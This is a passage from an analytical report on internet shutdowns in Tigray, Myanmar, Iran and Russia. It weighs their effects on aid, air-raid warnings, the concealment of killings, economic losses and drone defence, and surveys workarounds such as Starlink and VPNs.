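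Staff at Ayder hospital in Mekelle, the largest in Tigray, had gone nine months without pay and lacked most essential supplies when researchers interviewed them for *Lived experience of healthcare providers amidst war and siege*. Health officials elsewhere could not easily find out what was missing or where a disease was spreading. A World Health Organization spokesperson told Zelalem (2022), in *A Two-Year Internet Outage In Ethiopia Continues*, that staff had to deliver paper reports by hand and hold every meeting in person. Aid agencies also struggled to find out which villages needed food and whether roads were safe.

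Separated Tigrayan families relied on the few remaining links. Some recorded voice messages for intermediaries to send when they could get time on a satellite connection. Aid organisations mostly reserved these connections for their own work. Addis Standard's *Tigrayan families disconnected for over a year cautiously optimistic about peace agreement* reports that the messages often took several days to arrive. The Red Cross helped people in northern Ethiopia make more than 185,000 free calls and texts in nine months of 2022. Even if all of them had gone to or from Tigray, that would be about one for every 32 people there.

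Much of the suffering in Tigray would have happened even with the phones working. Between mid-December 2020 and early March 2021, months before the siege began, aid workers assessed 106 health facilities and found that 87% were not fully functioning, according to *Diabetes and natural and man-made disasters*. Soldiers had looted many of them or used them as bases. ACAPS's *One year of crisis in northern Ethiopia* (2021) describes how attacks on aid workers and insecurity on the roads also kept agencies out of most rural areas in the first months. Once the siege began, almost no medical supplies reached the region apart from small amounts from foreign donors. With working phones, hospitals could have reported shortages sooner, but the siege would still have kept most medicine out.

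Tigray lost banking for more than one reason. *Perilous medicine in Tigray*, a review of research on the war's effects on health, cites a report that the blockade covered cash as well as food, fuel, medicine and telecommunications. Reconnected branches would therefore soon have run out of banknotes. The order in which services returned also suggests more than one cause. After the truce, the city of Shire regained phone service while it still had no banks, power or internet, according to PBS's *Electricity, telecoms return to parts of Tigray following cease-fire with Ethiopia*. UN investigators concluded from the government's restrictions on aid that it had probably used starvation as a method of war.

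The blackout itself had the most effect where people needed information more than goods. With working phones, families could have learned who was alive, villagers could have received warnings about fighting, and agencies could have sent scarce food to the right place more easily. The physical siege contributed more than the blackout to the shortages of food and medicine. Estimates of the war's total deaths run into the hundreds of thousands, but they include the effects of both the siege and the blackout, so none of them measures deaths from the blackout alone.

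The siege and the blackout together also hid abuses. Outsiders could not enter Tigray, and witnesses inside could not send out photographs or names, so evidence of killings and rapes often emerged only when survivors escaped or contact briefly returned. Gohdes could not detect a similar effect from Syria's short national outages, partly because they lasted only days and thousands of people were already filming the war. During a long shutdown, witnesses may die or flee, and perpetrators have time to destroy evidence. According to Rosson and Anthonio, the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court accepted in a 2025 policy that shutdowns may help people commit international crimes.

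### Myanmar: air-raid warnings and aid

Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021. It has since fought ethnic armies and newer militias called People's Defence Forces, many of them loyal to a parallel government. Myanmar had at least 95 shutdowns in 2025, some of which lasted all year. The military cut phone service and mobile internet across most of Kachin State, in the north, on 21 July 2024, and the blackout was still in place two years later, according to Burma News International's *Two-Year Communications Blackout in Myanmar's Kachin State Deepens Humanitarian and Economic Crisis* (2026). Operators had restored a signal in some places, but it was too weak for a normal call.

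Estimates of the number of townships affected vary. *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (Freeman and Aung Naing Soe, 2026) puts the number fully or partly blocked at 131, or 40% of the country's 330. Shan News' *Starlink Restrictions Threaten Humanitarian Operations in Myanmar's Conflict Zones* reports that a coalition of civil society groups counted only about 80, even though the coalition included townships that lost service because of war damage. The lower count may leave out partial blocks.

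The clearest way a lost connection can kill is by blocking air-raid warnings. Myanmar's military bombs villages, and its opponents watch the bases and send a message online when an aircraft takes off. People near the likely target then have a few minutes to reach a shelter. On 7 November 2026, three gyrocopters (light aircraft) bombed a school and the homes around it in Kani township, Sagaing, killing 11 people, including four children. A resident told Radio Free Asia, in *No internet, no advance warning* (2026), that the local defence force had received a tip about the target but could not reach the village in time because it had no internet. About a month earlier, residents of another village had received a warning and left, and nobody died.

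This is one person's account, but the mechanism is simple and the two attacks were similar. National figures are weaker evidence that warnings save lives. From January to March 2026 the military carried out 423 airstrikes that killed 728 people, and 94% of the deaths occurred in areas without internet, according to the Myanmar Internet Project, a monitoring group quoted in Burma News International's *94% of Airstrike Deaths Occur in Internet Shutdown Areas* (2026). The military both bombs and disconnects the places where it is fighting, so a high percentage would be likely even if warnings made no difference. If 94% of the strikes also hit areas without internet, the average strike would have killed as many people in areas with internet as in areas without it.

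If an army always cuts the network before it attacks, the shutdown can become a warning and spoil the surprise the army hoped for. In January 2025 Myanmar's military cut phone and internet service in Tamu, a township on the Indian border, while it was bombing nearby towns. An aid worker quoted by Rosson and Anthonio said that people kept watching their phones and took cover in underground shelters as soon as the signal dropped.

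Athan, a Burmese free expression group, found that disconnected communities were losing medical aid and information about which roads were safe for people fleeing and whether their relatives had got out. In Kachin, residents could not follow weather forecasts or call rescue teams during seasonal floods, and traders could not use mobile banking to deal with Yangon and Mandalay, the country's largest cities. Some of these problems are easier to attribute to the shutdown than those in Tigray, because people in Myanmar could still move goods. But the war and daily power cuts would have hurt trade even if the network had been running.

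Shutdowns have also delayed news of attacks. In October 2022 Myanmar's military dropped four bombs on a gathering of a Kachin rebel organisation in Hpakant township, killing more than 80 people. The bombs fell at about 8:30 pm, but under the blackout local media could not report the attack until the next day, according to Access Now's *Internet Shutdowns Shroud And Facilitate Brutality Of Myanmar Junta's Airstrike In Hpakant*.

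### Satellite dishes, radios and foreign SIM cards

Burmese civilians and fighters have built a substitute network, mostly from Starlink dishes. Starlink has no licence in Myanmar, so suppliers activated the dishes in countries such as Malaysia and the Philippines before bringing them across the border. One dish can serve a village through a shared Wi-Fi point. A member of one local body told democracy.community that resistance administrators in Sagaing have used the service for online training, intelligence and airstrike warnings.

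Radios relay messages to people without internet access. Freeman and Aung Naing Soe describe a resistance fighter who received a message about a jet taking off and shouted a warning into a walkie-talkie linked to loudspeakers in a village with no internet. One connected person could therefore warn hundreds of others. Near the borders, people also use Thai, Chinese or Indian SIM cards, which connect to masts in those countries. These are cheaper than a satellite dish but work only a short distance into Myanmar.

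The dishes made civilians and fighters dependent on SpaceX, the company that runs Starlink. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals in Myanmar that it suspected fraud gangs were using. In July 2026 it tightened its roaming rules so that terminals go offline after 30 days outside the country where they are registered. Athan found that more than 20% of the Starlink devices in Myanmar had lost service between June and October. More than 120 others went offline in the western state of Rakhine from 18 November, according to DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026). Most ordinary phone and internet lines there had been down since late 2023.

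The fraud gangs adapted more easily than the villagers. Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink's Policy* (2026) reports that the gangs split into smaller operations and moved inland, where they could use domestic internet services, and that their business grew. A coalition of 255 civil society groups warned that the restrictions affected more than 13 million people, nearly a quarter of the population. The figure is its estimate of how many people depend on satellite connections, so it is larger than the number who had lost service.

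Resistance groups in Myanmar have sometimes restricted internet access for their own security. After the military recaptured the town of Indaw in Sagaing on 30 April 2026, resistance groups banned Starlink Wi-Fi in the surrounding township because they feared for the security of their operations. Internet in Myanmar's *Starlink Wi-Fi Temporarily Suspended in Indaw Township* (2026) reports that the ban covered homes and public Wi-Fi points but exempted the offices of the parallel government. A resistance administration in the eastern state of Karenni suspended Starlink for a month because informants were reporting troop movements to the military in real time, according to Burma News International's *Due to Informants, Starlink Services Ordered to Be Suspended*.

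These bans make sense for groups that have radios and can exempt their own offices. Residents lose their air-raid warnings whichever side cuts the connection. After more than five years of the military's shutdowns, resistance fighters can still pass messages and organise, though with more difficulty and more gaps in communication.

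## Iran 2019–2026: a state that can cut itself off

Iran's government imposed two national shutdowns in the first five months of 2026, one during mass protests in January and one during a war with the United States and Israel. The second lasted 87 days, about 16 times as long as Egypt's in 2011. The government could sustain the second shutdown because it had spent more than a decade building a domestic network that works without foreign connections, and could choose who kept access to the global internet.

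### Two gateways and a domestic network

Nearly all traffic between Iran and other countries passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), so a single order to TIC can disconnect hundreds of separately run networks without any action by their operators. A research institute runs a second, much smaller gateway, which mainly serves universities. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) cites reports that the government also controls all the major phone companies in one way or another.

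The domestic part is called the National Information Network. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, recalls mapping it in its early stages in 2012. Iranian networks were exchanging traffic for addresses that begin with 10. Organisations use these addresses internally, and routers on the public internet do not forward traffic to them. Customers all over Iran can connect to a bank's server with such an address, but nobody abroad can.

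A technical report by Filterwatch (2026), a project that monitors Iranian internet policy, lists government sites, banks, shops, approved news outlets and some health and education services among those the state favours. Iranians can also use domestic messaging apps such as Rubika and Bale, although many suspect that the state monitors them, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion* (2026). These services make a shutdown easier for the government to sustain, because officials are under less pressure to reconnect the country if people can still pay for food and civil servants can still work.

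### From withdrawn routes to a filter at the border

In November 2019, people across Iran protested against a rise in fuel prices, and the government cut the country's foreign connections. According to Filterwatch's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), the shutdown took more than 24 hours to cover the country because each provider carried it out separately. Some withdrew their BGP routes, while others kept the routes and blocked the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iran's address blocks visible in the global routing system fell from 85.1% to 54.7%.

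Filterwatch puts the length of the 2019 shutdown at six days, and Madory at almost two weeks. Parts of the domestic network stayed available. Security forces killed several hundred protesters, according to Iran Human Rights' *Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests* (2026). The government cut access only after the demonstrations had spread, so, as in Egypt, the shutdown came too late to stop people from organising the first gatherings.

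During the protests of September 2022, which followed the death of a young woman, Mahsa Amini, in police custody, the authorities imposed a narrower shutdown. They cut mobile networks at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in all, but left fixed lines on to limit the economic and political damage.

The government changed its method again in June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Israel. It left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the national gateway. Engineers falsified DNS answers, let only approved kinds of traffic through, and used deep packet inspection to find and block VPNs. International traffic fell by about 90%.

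Discarding traffic at the gateway instead of withdrawing routes lets TIC exempt chosen users. It also makes the country look online in BGP data, where between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks stayed visible throughout both shutdowns of 2026.

### January 2026: the blackout and the killings

A currency collapse set off new protests on 28 December 2025. From the next day, the authorities slowed or cut connections in parts of Tehran and other cities where people were likely to protest. Phones appeared connected, but apps would not load.

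These local cuts reduced human traffic more than automated traffic. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers pages for many websites, estimates whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. Aceto and colleagues found in its data that human traffic from Iran had fallen to about 35% of its earlier peak by 4 January, while the automated share of traffic grew. They suggest that people gave up on unreliable connections while programs kept sending requests. A public holiday on 2 January may explain part of the fall, and Cloudflare can misclassify requests.

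The national shutdown began on 8 January. That afternoon, TIC withdrew its routes for IPv6, a newer address system that carries less than 1% of Iran's traffic. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* reports that total traffic fell by nearly 90% in the half hour from 8 pm. By 10:15 pm it had almost stopped. In 2019, the government needed more than a day to do this.

The January shutdown also went further than the one in 2019. For the first part of it, the authorities also disabled much of the domestic network, landlines and even the special SIM cards of privileged users, probably to keep protesters from coordinating over Iranian apps. A domestic network protects the economy from a shutdown only if the government leaves it running, and the government gave up that protection to isolate people from each other.

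Recorded protests did fall. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counted 178 on 8 January, the most on any day of the movement (L'Orient Today, 2026), and 60 on 10 January (LatestLY). The following week, the count fell to seven on one day (Fakti) and to zero on 14 and 15 January.

But security forces began killing protesters on a far larger scale on the night the internet went down. Amnesty International (2026) describes massacres of thousands of people on 8 and 9 January, followed by thousands of arrests, night-time curfews and armed patrols in the major cities. Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based in London, reported that an unnamed senior official told a closed meeting that the security forces could act without restriction on those two days in order to spread fear and deter further protest.

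The killings explain the drop in protests better than the blackout does. Two days into a blackout that had also taken down phones and domestic apps, people were still holding at least 60 protests, so many of them could organise without a network. Anyone who had seen soldiers fire into a crowd had reason to stay at home. Still, the blackout may have made it harder for people to regroup. No comparison can separate the two effects, because the killings and the blackout began within hours of each other and covered the whole country. The institute also warned that the shutdown made protests harder to count.

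The government gained more clearly from concealment. Estimates of the deaths still differ several-fold:

- Iran Human Rights, a campaign group, had counted at least 3,428 people killed by 14 January.
- Iranian authorities had verified at least 5,000 deaths, including about 500 members of the security forces, according to a Reuters report quoted by CIVICUS Monitor.
- A human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 by 28 January and was investigating 17,091 more, according to the British government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026).
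- OSW's *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (2026), from a Polish research institute, puts the number of demonstrators killed at around 13,000, which it describes as a moderate estimate.

With phones and the internet down, families and reporters could not compare names or send out footage while the killings were going on.

### The wartime shutdown

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026, and their strikes killed the supreme leader and other senior officials. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that most of Iran's international internet traffic disappeared at 07:06 GMT that day and some of the rest at 11:47, leaving less than 1% of the normal volume. This time the domestic network kept running, though users complained of poor service and heavy censorship.

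Officials called the shutdown a military necessity. In June 2025 they had similarly said that cutting the internet would stop Israeli infiltration, cyberattacks and drones. These threats depend on the network in different ways, so a shutdown would not affect them equally.

The argument is most plausible for cyberattacks. Hackers abroad who want to explore an Iranian server must send it commands and receive its replies, and a gateway that discards foreign traffic stops both. Worldcrunch reports that hackers had hit banks, government servers and military systems in the days before the 2025 shutdown. But attackers could still try to get in through the approved connections, and malicious software already inside a network could keep running, as it had in Egypt. A shutdown can also weaken defences. Iran Daily's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran's digital economy to brink* reports a warning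 from the Tehran E-commerce Association that the loss of access was disrupting updates to security equipment. The association wanted the internet back, but the problem is real, because many security products download their updates from abroad.

Organisations can get some of the same protection by disconnecting only themselves. From 11 January, the state-owned Pars Oil and Gas Company withdrew its own routes at about 5 pm every day and restored them at 8 am. Madory does not report a reason, but such a schedule would keep attackers out overnight without affecting other Iranians' internet access.

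A shutdown mostly affects amateur spies. It prevents a resident from sending a foreign contact a photograph of a missile launcher, but a trained agent can carry a satellite terminal. Drones depend on the network only if someone steers them over it. An operator abroad would lose control of a drone that used an Iranian SIM card, but an operator inside the country might still reach it over the domestic network. The aircraft and missiles that did most of the bombing did not need Iran's internet, and Madory describes daily bombardment while the country was offline.

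A proper test would compare the number of successful intrusions with and without the shutdown. Outsiders can't make that comparison because Iran's government discloses little about how it runs its networks. Iranian officials also disagreed about shutdowns. Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, warned in May that long shutdowns were themselves a threat to national security, according to *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*.

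The timing also counts against the military explanation. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but the government kept the internet off for another 48 days, more than half of the blackout's total length. Some military concern could have remained, since the truce was fragile and hackers could have ignored it. *Why has Iran lifted the internet blackout now?* (Raleigh, 2026), by the head of the conflict database ACLED, traces the blackout to the January uprising and not to the war. That overstates the continuity, since much of the traffic had come back in February. But a government that had just killed thousands of protesters had reasons besides the war to fear letting people communicate online.

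Civilians lost information that could have protected them. Filterwatch found that during the 2025 war some people got lost while fleeing because the government had blocked Google Maps. The government had also blocked the one-time codes that foreign services send to confirm a login, which pushed people towards domestic apps with weaker security.

### Who stayed online

Senior officials have "white" SIM cards that give unfiltered access to the global internet. During the shutdowns of 2026, the government gave selected businesses and professions more limited access. This access began in January with a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, where applicants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address and promise in writing not to misuse the connection.

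The wartime version was a paid service called Internet Pro. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, approved it "to preserve businesses during times of crisis", a government spokesperson said (Arab News, *Iran eases Internet curbs for businesses as blackout enters third month*). In April the Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register.

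Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) explains how an applicant gets a connection:

1. The applicant shows a business licence, commercial card or similar proof of eligibility to a phone company.
2. The company checks that the applicant's national identity number matches the registered owner of the SIM card.
3. The applicant accepts responsibility for how the connection is used.
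4. The company activates access from a specific internet address, often a permanent one, so that the authorities can trace everything the user does.

Approved users could reach only part of the internet. On 4 April, three users of the country's largest mobile operator could open WhatsApp but not Telegram. The system therefore lets the government restore the services an exporter needs while cutting off most of the population, and gives it a record of what the exporter does.

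Filterwatch concluded in April that the government meant to make disconnection the permanent default. The general reopening in May counts against the strongest version of that claim, though tiered access could return in the next crisis. Iran's leaders also disagreed about the restrictions. Gulf News' *Digital bomb* reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian's office called unequal access unfair, while hardliners defended the restrictions as protection against cyberattacks.

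Exemptions made the shutdown harder to enforce, because anyone with an approved connection could share or sell it. Madory saw sudden drops in the remaining traffic on 2, 5 and 15 March, the last during a reported crackdown on approved users. Internet Pro SIM cards also reached the black market.

### What the shutdowns cost

Ministers, trade bodies and outside groups have published estimates of the losses from the shutdowns. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by the Iranian digital rights group ASL19, collects several of them. Others appeared in Iran Daily's *Deputy minister* and *Shutdown shock*, and in Bernama's *Iran's Internet Shutdown Causes Daily Losses of Over US$20 Million* (2026). Femena (2026), a women's rights organisation, puts the loss from the June 2025 shutdown at $1.5 million an hour.

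| Who made the estimate | Loss per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Femena, for June 2025 | $36 million | Not specified |
| Computer Engineers Organisation, for January 2026 | Over $20 million | Economic losses, heaviest among digital companies |
| Communications minister Sattar Hashemi, in January 2026 | $32–38 million | The digital economy and side effects |
| Deputy minister Ehsan Chitsaz | $14.1 million | Direct losses in the digital sector |
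| Afshin Kolahi, Chamber of Commerce, in April 2026 | $30–40 million, or $70–80 million with indirect losses | The whole economy |
| Factnameh, a fact-checking site | $40.6 million | The digital economy's share of GDP |
| Abbas Ashtiani of the computing trade guild | $10–15 million, later $30–35 million | Direct and indirect losses and lost profit |
| Iran Blockchain Association, for about 70 days to May 2026 | $16.6–44.3 million | The digital economy |

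Several estimates fall between $30 million and $40 million, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they may share the same starting point. Factnameh multiplied Iran's daily output of $1.016 billion by a digital share of 4%, which is the direct-loss formula described earlier. The ministry did not explain its method. Exchange rates add more uncertainty. The minister's figure of 50 trillion rials is $32 million at the market rate and $38 million at an official one, while Baghishov (2026), in *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*, converts it to $50 million. Ashtiani's estimate more than doubled within weeks.

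At Factnameh's rate, the 87-day shutdown cost about $3.5 billion, or just under 1% of a year's output. The direct loss was smaller, because the formula counts the output of Iranian banking and shopping apps as lost even though they kept working on the domestic network. Indirect losses raise the total. Kolahi told the chamber that Iran was inflicting a daily loss on itself equal to the price of four large bridges.

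Job losses are harder to attribute to the shutdown. A deputy labour minister said in April that the war had destroyed one million jobs and put two million people out of work directly or indirectly, but those figures include losses from bombed factories and disrupted trade. Hashemi's figure of ten million covers everyone whose work depends on the internet, whether or not they lost their jobs.

Individual accounts show the shutdown's effects more clearly. In RFE/RL's *Women Bear The Brunt Of Iran's Internet Blackout*, a yoga teacher lost her only income because she could not hold online classes. A woman in a north-western village had spent five years building up customers for homemade food on Instagram, and her sales fell almost to zero. An editor described an advertising company and a publishing house that each laid off 80% of their staff, mostly women. Many Iranian women had turned to online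 work because they could do it from home while caring for children or elderly relatives.

### How long the traffic took to return

A little traffic returned ten days after the January cut, and a larger but still partial recovery followed on 27 January, after 19 days. Aceto and colleagues cite measurements that put traffic then at only a quarter of its earlier level. The authorities had whitelisted services including Google search, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT and the programming site GitHub, but Instagram, Telegram and YouTube still required a VPN.

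The wartime shutdown ended on 26 May, after Pezeshkian ordered access restored. A hardline member of parliament called the reopening illegal (Arab Times, *Iran Official Says Internet Shutdown Losses Cannot Be Recovered*, 2026). Traffic returned to 40% of the year's peak within a day, but Cloudflare (2026) found that 91.6% of web requests came from Tehran. Traffic later rose as high as 90% of its pre-shutdown level, then settled at about 59% (Ohlsen, *Natural disasters and government interference*, 2026). That was close to February's volume, so traffic had recovered from the wartime shutdown but not from the January one.

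Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that two days after the reopening, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its level before the cutoff, while the network analysis company Kentik put traffic at about 40%. The figures differ because NetBlocks measures how many devices can connect and Kentik measures how much data they transfer, so a phone with a slow connection and most of its apps blocked raises NetBlocks' figure far more than Kentik's.

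Counting the devices that respond from Iran can mislead even more. Between early April and mid-May, scans from abroad showed the number rising from about 11,000 to 73,000, which looked like a gradual reopening of the network. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to equipment at the national gateway that was sending false replies on behalf of unused addresses. When they tested each address block directly, only about 2% responded throughout this period. Some other devices that appeared to have stayed online were Iranian services hosted abroad, which TIC had never been able to block foreign users from reaching.

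Businesses recovered more slowly than the network. A games influencer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that his audience had disappeared while he was offline, because YouTube and Instagram no longer recommended his videos. Many customers had found other suppliers or had no money to spend.

### VPNs, resold connections and satellite dishes

Iranians had years of practice evading censorship before the shutdowns. A survey by the Tehran Chamber of Commerce's e-commerce association found that about 82% of users relied on VPNs. At the worst point of the filtering in June 2025, the circumvention tool Psiphon still connected 1.5 million people, about a third of its usual number. Ceno, a browser that passes pages between users' devices, grew from 600 active devices to nearly 8,000 in a month.

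These tools need some foreign traffic to hide in, so a more complete shutdown defeats most of them. In the 2026 war, people bought "configurations", settings that routed their traffic through one of the few working connections. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) draws on interviews with ten business owners, technicians and users, and reports prices of 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte, 40 to 70 times the cost of getting around the filters before the war. Sellers may have been reselling approved connections, in which case the exemptions supplied the black market. Most people could afford little data at those prices. One user recalled switching on a VPN for a minute, loading as many posts as possible, and switching it off to read them.

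Starlink is a more serious limit on the government's power because its traffic does not pass through TIC. Starlink began accepting connections from Iran after the 2022 protests, without a government licence. In November 2025 a board of the International Telecommunication Union strongly urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering Starlink's satellites, to have the service switched off in Iran. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued.

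The government has therefore targeted the users. An Iranian law treats using Starlink as espionage, which can carry the death penalty. During the January shutdown, the authorities searched for dishes and jammed the signal in some cities. The service was free at the time and had tens of thousands of users, according to activists quoted by EA WorldView (2026). Smugglers charged up to $2,000 for a terminal that cost about $550 in neighbouring countries.

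Even 90,000 Starlink users would have been only one Iranian in a thousand. A few connected people can get footage of a massacre out of the country, and neighbours can share a dish, but the shutdowns of 2026 still disconnected almost everyone.

That could change if Starlink dishes become common. On 30 September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that widespread use of Starlink would leave the state unable to cut the internet in a crisis, and that it "would be forced to completely cut electricity" instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, reads the remark as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, and found no other official who repeated it.

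Carrying out the threat to cut power would stop hospitals, water pumps, banks and much of the government's own work, including the domestic network that let it sustain long shutdowns. The satellite dishes might keep working, since they can run on batteries or generators. Protesters need only a few minutes of power to send a video or agree on a meeting place, so a government would have to keep the electricity off for far longer than most of its own services could withstand.

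## Russia 2025–2026: cutting mobile internet to stop drones

Drones have been the main official reason for internet shutdowns in Russia since May 2025, when regional authorities began switching off mobile data to hinder Ukrainian attacks. Iranian officials also cited drones, but as one of several reasons. The stated target in Russia is the drones themselves, which may use the mobile network. The shutdowns probably hinder attacks that a pilot steers from far away, but most long-range drones can reach a fixed target without a mobile connection.

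### What a drone can do with a mobile connection

A drone can carry an LTE modem, the part that connects a phone to a 4G network, and exchange data with an operator at any distance as long as it flies within range of a mast. Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, describes four possible uses, which depend on the network to different degrees:

| Use | What the modem does | Effect of a data cut |
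|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Reports the drone's position and condition to its command | Planners learn less for the next attack, but the drone flies on |
| Video | Sends pictures from an onboard camera | The operator can no longer see the target |
| Control | Receives steering commands | The drone must continue on autopilot or fail |
| Position | Uses signals from nearby masts to work out where the drone is | Online location services fail, though masts that stay on still identify themselves |

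Long-range drones usually navigate with an inertial system, which tracks the drone's own motion but accumulates errors, and a satellite receiver, which corrects them. Defenders can jam the satellite signal or replace it with a false one. Drones can also use mobile masts to correct the errors, but defenders can switch the masts off. Meduza reports that both Russia and Ukraine therefore treat mobile networks as a supplement, and that most long-range drones work without them. Where crashed drones have contained modems, the modems were mainly for telemetry, which could help planners route later strikes around heavy jamming and air defences.

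Live control matters more for attacks on targets that sometimes move. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine sent more than 100 small drones against Russian airbases and hit more than 20 aircraft, according to analysts cited in The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June*. Pilots in Ukraine, thousands of kilometres away, steered the drones over the mobile network. Video over that network lags too much for chasing a moving vehicle, but bombers at an airbase change position only occasionally, and open-source autopilot software compensated for the delay.

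A data cut around those bases could have seriously disrupted the attack. But officials would have needed to impose it before they knew an attack was coming, which gives them a reason to keep data off near important sites for long periods. *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) reports that although the Ulyanovsk region does not border Ukraine, its authorities have said some districts will have no mobile internet until the war ends.

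### How the cuts spread

Regions near the front had lost mobile service at times since early in the war. In May 2025 Moscow lost it too, around the Victory Day parade, which several foreign leaders attended. The cuts multiplied after Spiderweb. Na Svyazi ("In Touch"), a volunteer monitoring project, counted 10 shutdowns in the first four months of the year, 69 in May, 662 in June and 2,099 in July (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). The monthly number settled at around 1,700 in the autumn, and the year's total reached 11,900 (Goble, 2026).

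These totals are far higher than Top10VPN's 57 shutdowns for the same year, probably because Na Svyazi counts each region separately on each day. *Russia Counters Ukrainian Drones by Turning Off Russians’ Mobile Internet*, a New York Times story republished by UAS Vision, reports that by late July parts of at least 73 regions were losing mobile internet for a few hours every day. An average of 68 regions a day would produce July's total, so the count is a better guide to how widespread the cuts were than to how many decisions officials made. UNITED24 Media reports that by the end of the year shutdowns had affected the Nizhny Novgorod region on 202 days, the Rostov region on 200 and Moscow on 199.

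To reduce the disruption, the digital ministry announced a whitelist in August 2025 and published the first version in September. It covered government services, state media and Russian social networks, and the ministry later added banks, shops, food delivery and the main taxi services. The whitelist gives all mobile users access to selected services, unlike Iran's system, which gave wider access only to selected users. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that every listed service has its infrastructure in Russia and must by law share information with state agencies.

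The whitelist had reached 57 regions by December 2025. Kolomychenko suggests that it had not spread further because some operators lacked the deep packet inspection equipment to enforce it. Companies had no official way to apply, and the private companies on the list had close ties to the Kremlin. Approved sites also failed at times. Kolomychenko doubts that Russia could rely on a whitelist permanently, because the country has more than six million companies and sole traders, and many of their sites depend on foreign hosting and software. Each change of address or supplier would require an update to the list.

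The government also tried to cut off drones without cutting off everyone nearby. From 10 November 2025, operators had to block mobile data on SIM cards that had been roaming abroad or inactive for more than 72 hours. Cards returning from abroad lose data for 24 hours, except for whitelisted sites. The aim is to leave a drone that crosses the border with such a card without a connection when it arrives. A person can end the block early by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for machines.

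Meduza points out that Ukrainian agents can easily get round the rule by buying Russian SIM cards, solving the puzzles and installing the cards afterwards. The delay would also have done little against Spiderweb if its drones carried cards already active in Russia. The government also drafted plans for a register of approved devices, identified by the serial number built into every phone and modem. Networks would refuse any device not on it. That could stop an unregistered modem even with an active card, but a smuggler could still use a modem from a registered phone.

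In March 2026 the cuts spread to central Moscow, where they lasted almost three weeks. Dmitry Peskov, the president's spokesperson, said they would last as long as safety required. Sergei Boyarsky, who heads the parliamentary committee on information policy, called shutdowns a "new norm" and said that even whitelisted services could go offline.

Shutdowns remained widespread in the autumn. On 21 September, 59 regions reported restrictions (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*). Amnezia, a VPN provider, recorded only 80 incidents in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, but it also saw a new pattern of cuts beginning simultaneously in several regions or at several operators (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). In October the digital ministry was drafting uniform rules for adding sites to the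 whitelist, according to the Russian technology news site CNews (2026, *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»*). On 23 November, residents of Moscow and St Petersburg reported trouble with both mobile and home connections. This may have been an ordinary outage, as Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) gives no known cause.

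### Do the cuts stop drones?

Some Russians involved in air defence say the shutdowns work. An unnamed regional official told The Insider that they were "fairly effective" and that authorities used them only during an attack. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, said drones had stopped hitting their targets. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation expert, replied that long-range strikes do not rely on mobile internet and that Russia's belief in the shutdowns only helps Ukraine. All three have reason to support their own side's account.

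Counts of successful strikes contradict Tovkach. A Ukrainian open-source project recorded 23 hits on Russian targets in March 2025, 11 in April and 21 in May. Military reports recorded at least 15 in the first 18 days of June. The Insider counted 161 shutdowns in those 18 days, up from 39 in all of May. Hits therefore rose from about 0.7 a day in May to at least 0.8 in June while shutdowns became much more common, although the two daily rates come from different sources.

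A rise in hits does not prove that the cuts failed, because Ukraine may also have launched more drones. If it launched twice as many and the cuts made a third of them miss, hits would still rise by a third. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian lawyer who specialises in internet law, told Antoniuk that the cuts "certainly" reduce attacks to some extent, but that the number of attacks has grown. Measuring the effect would require comparing the share of drones that reached their targets with and without mobile data, under similar jamming and air defences, but Russia's military censorship hides much of the information needed.

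The Insider also found that only 78 of the 200 shutdowns between 1 May and 18 June coincided with a drone attack, and at least 26 regions lost service without any reported drone activity. This contradicts the regional official's claim that authorities cut access only during attacks. It is weaker evidence on whether cuts work, because The Insider didn't compare how drones perform with and without a connection. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) adds that officials may cut access as a precaution when they fear for a military site. Cuts meant to prevent another attack like Spiderweb would usually not coincide with one.

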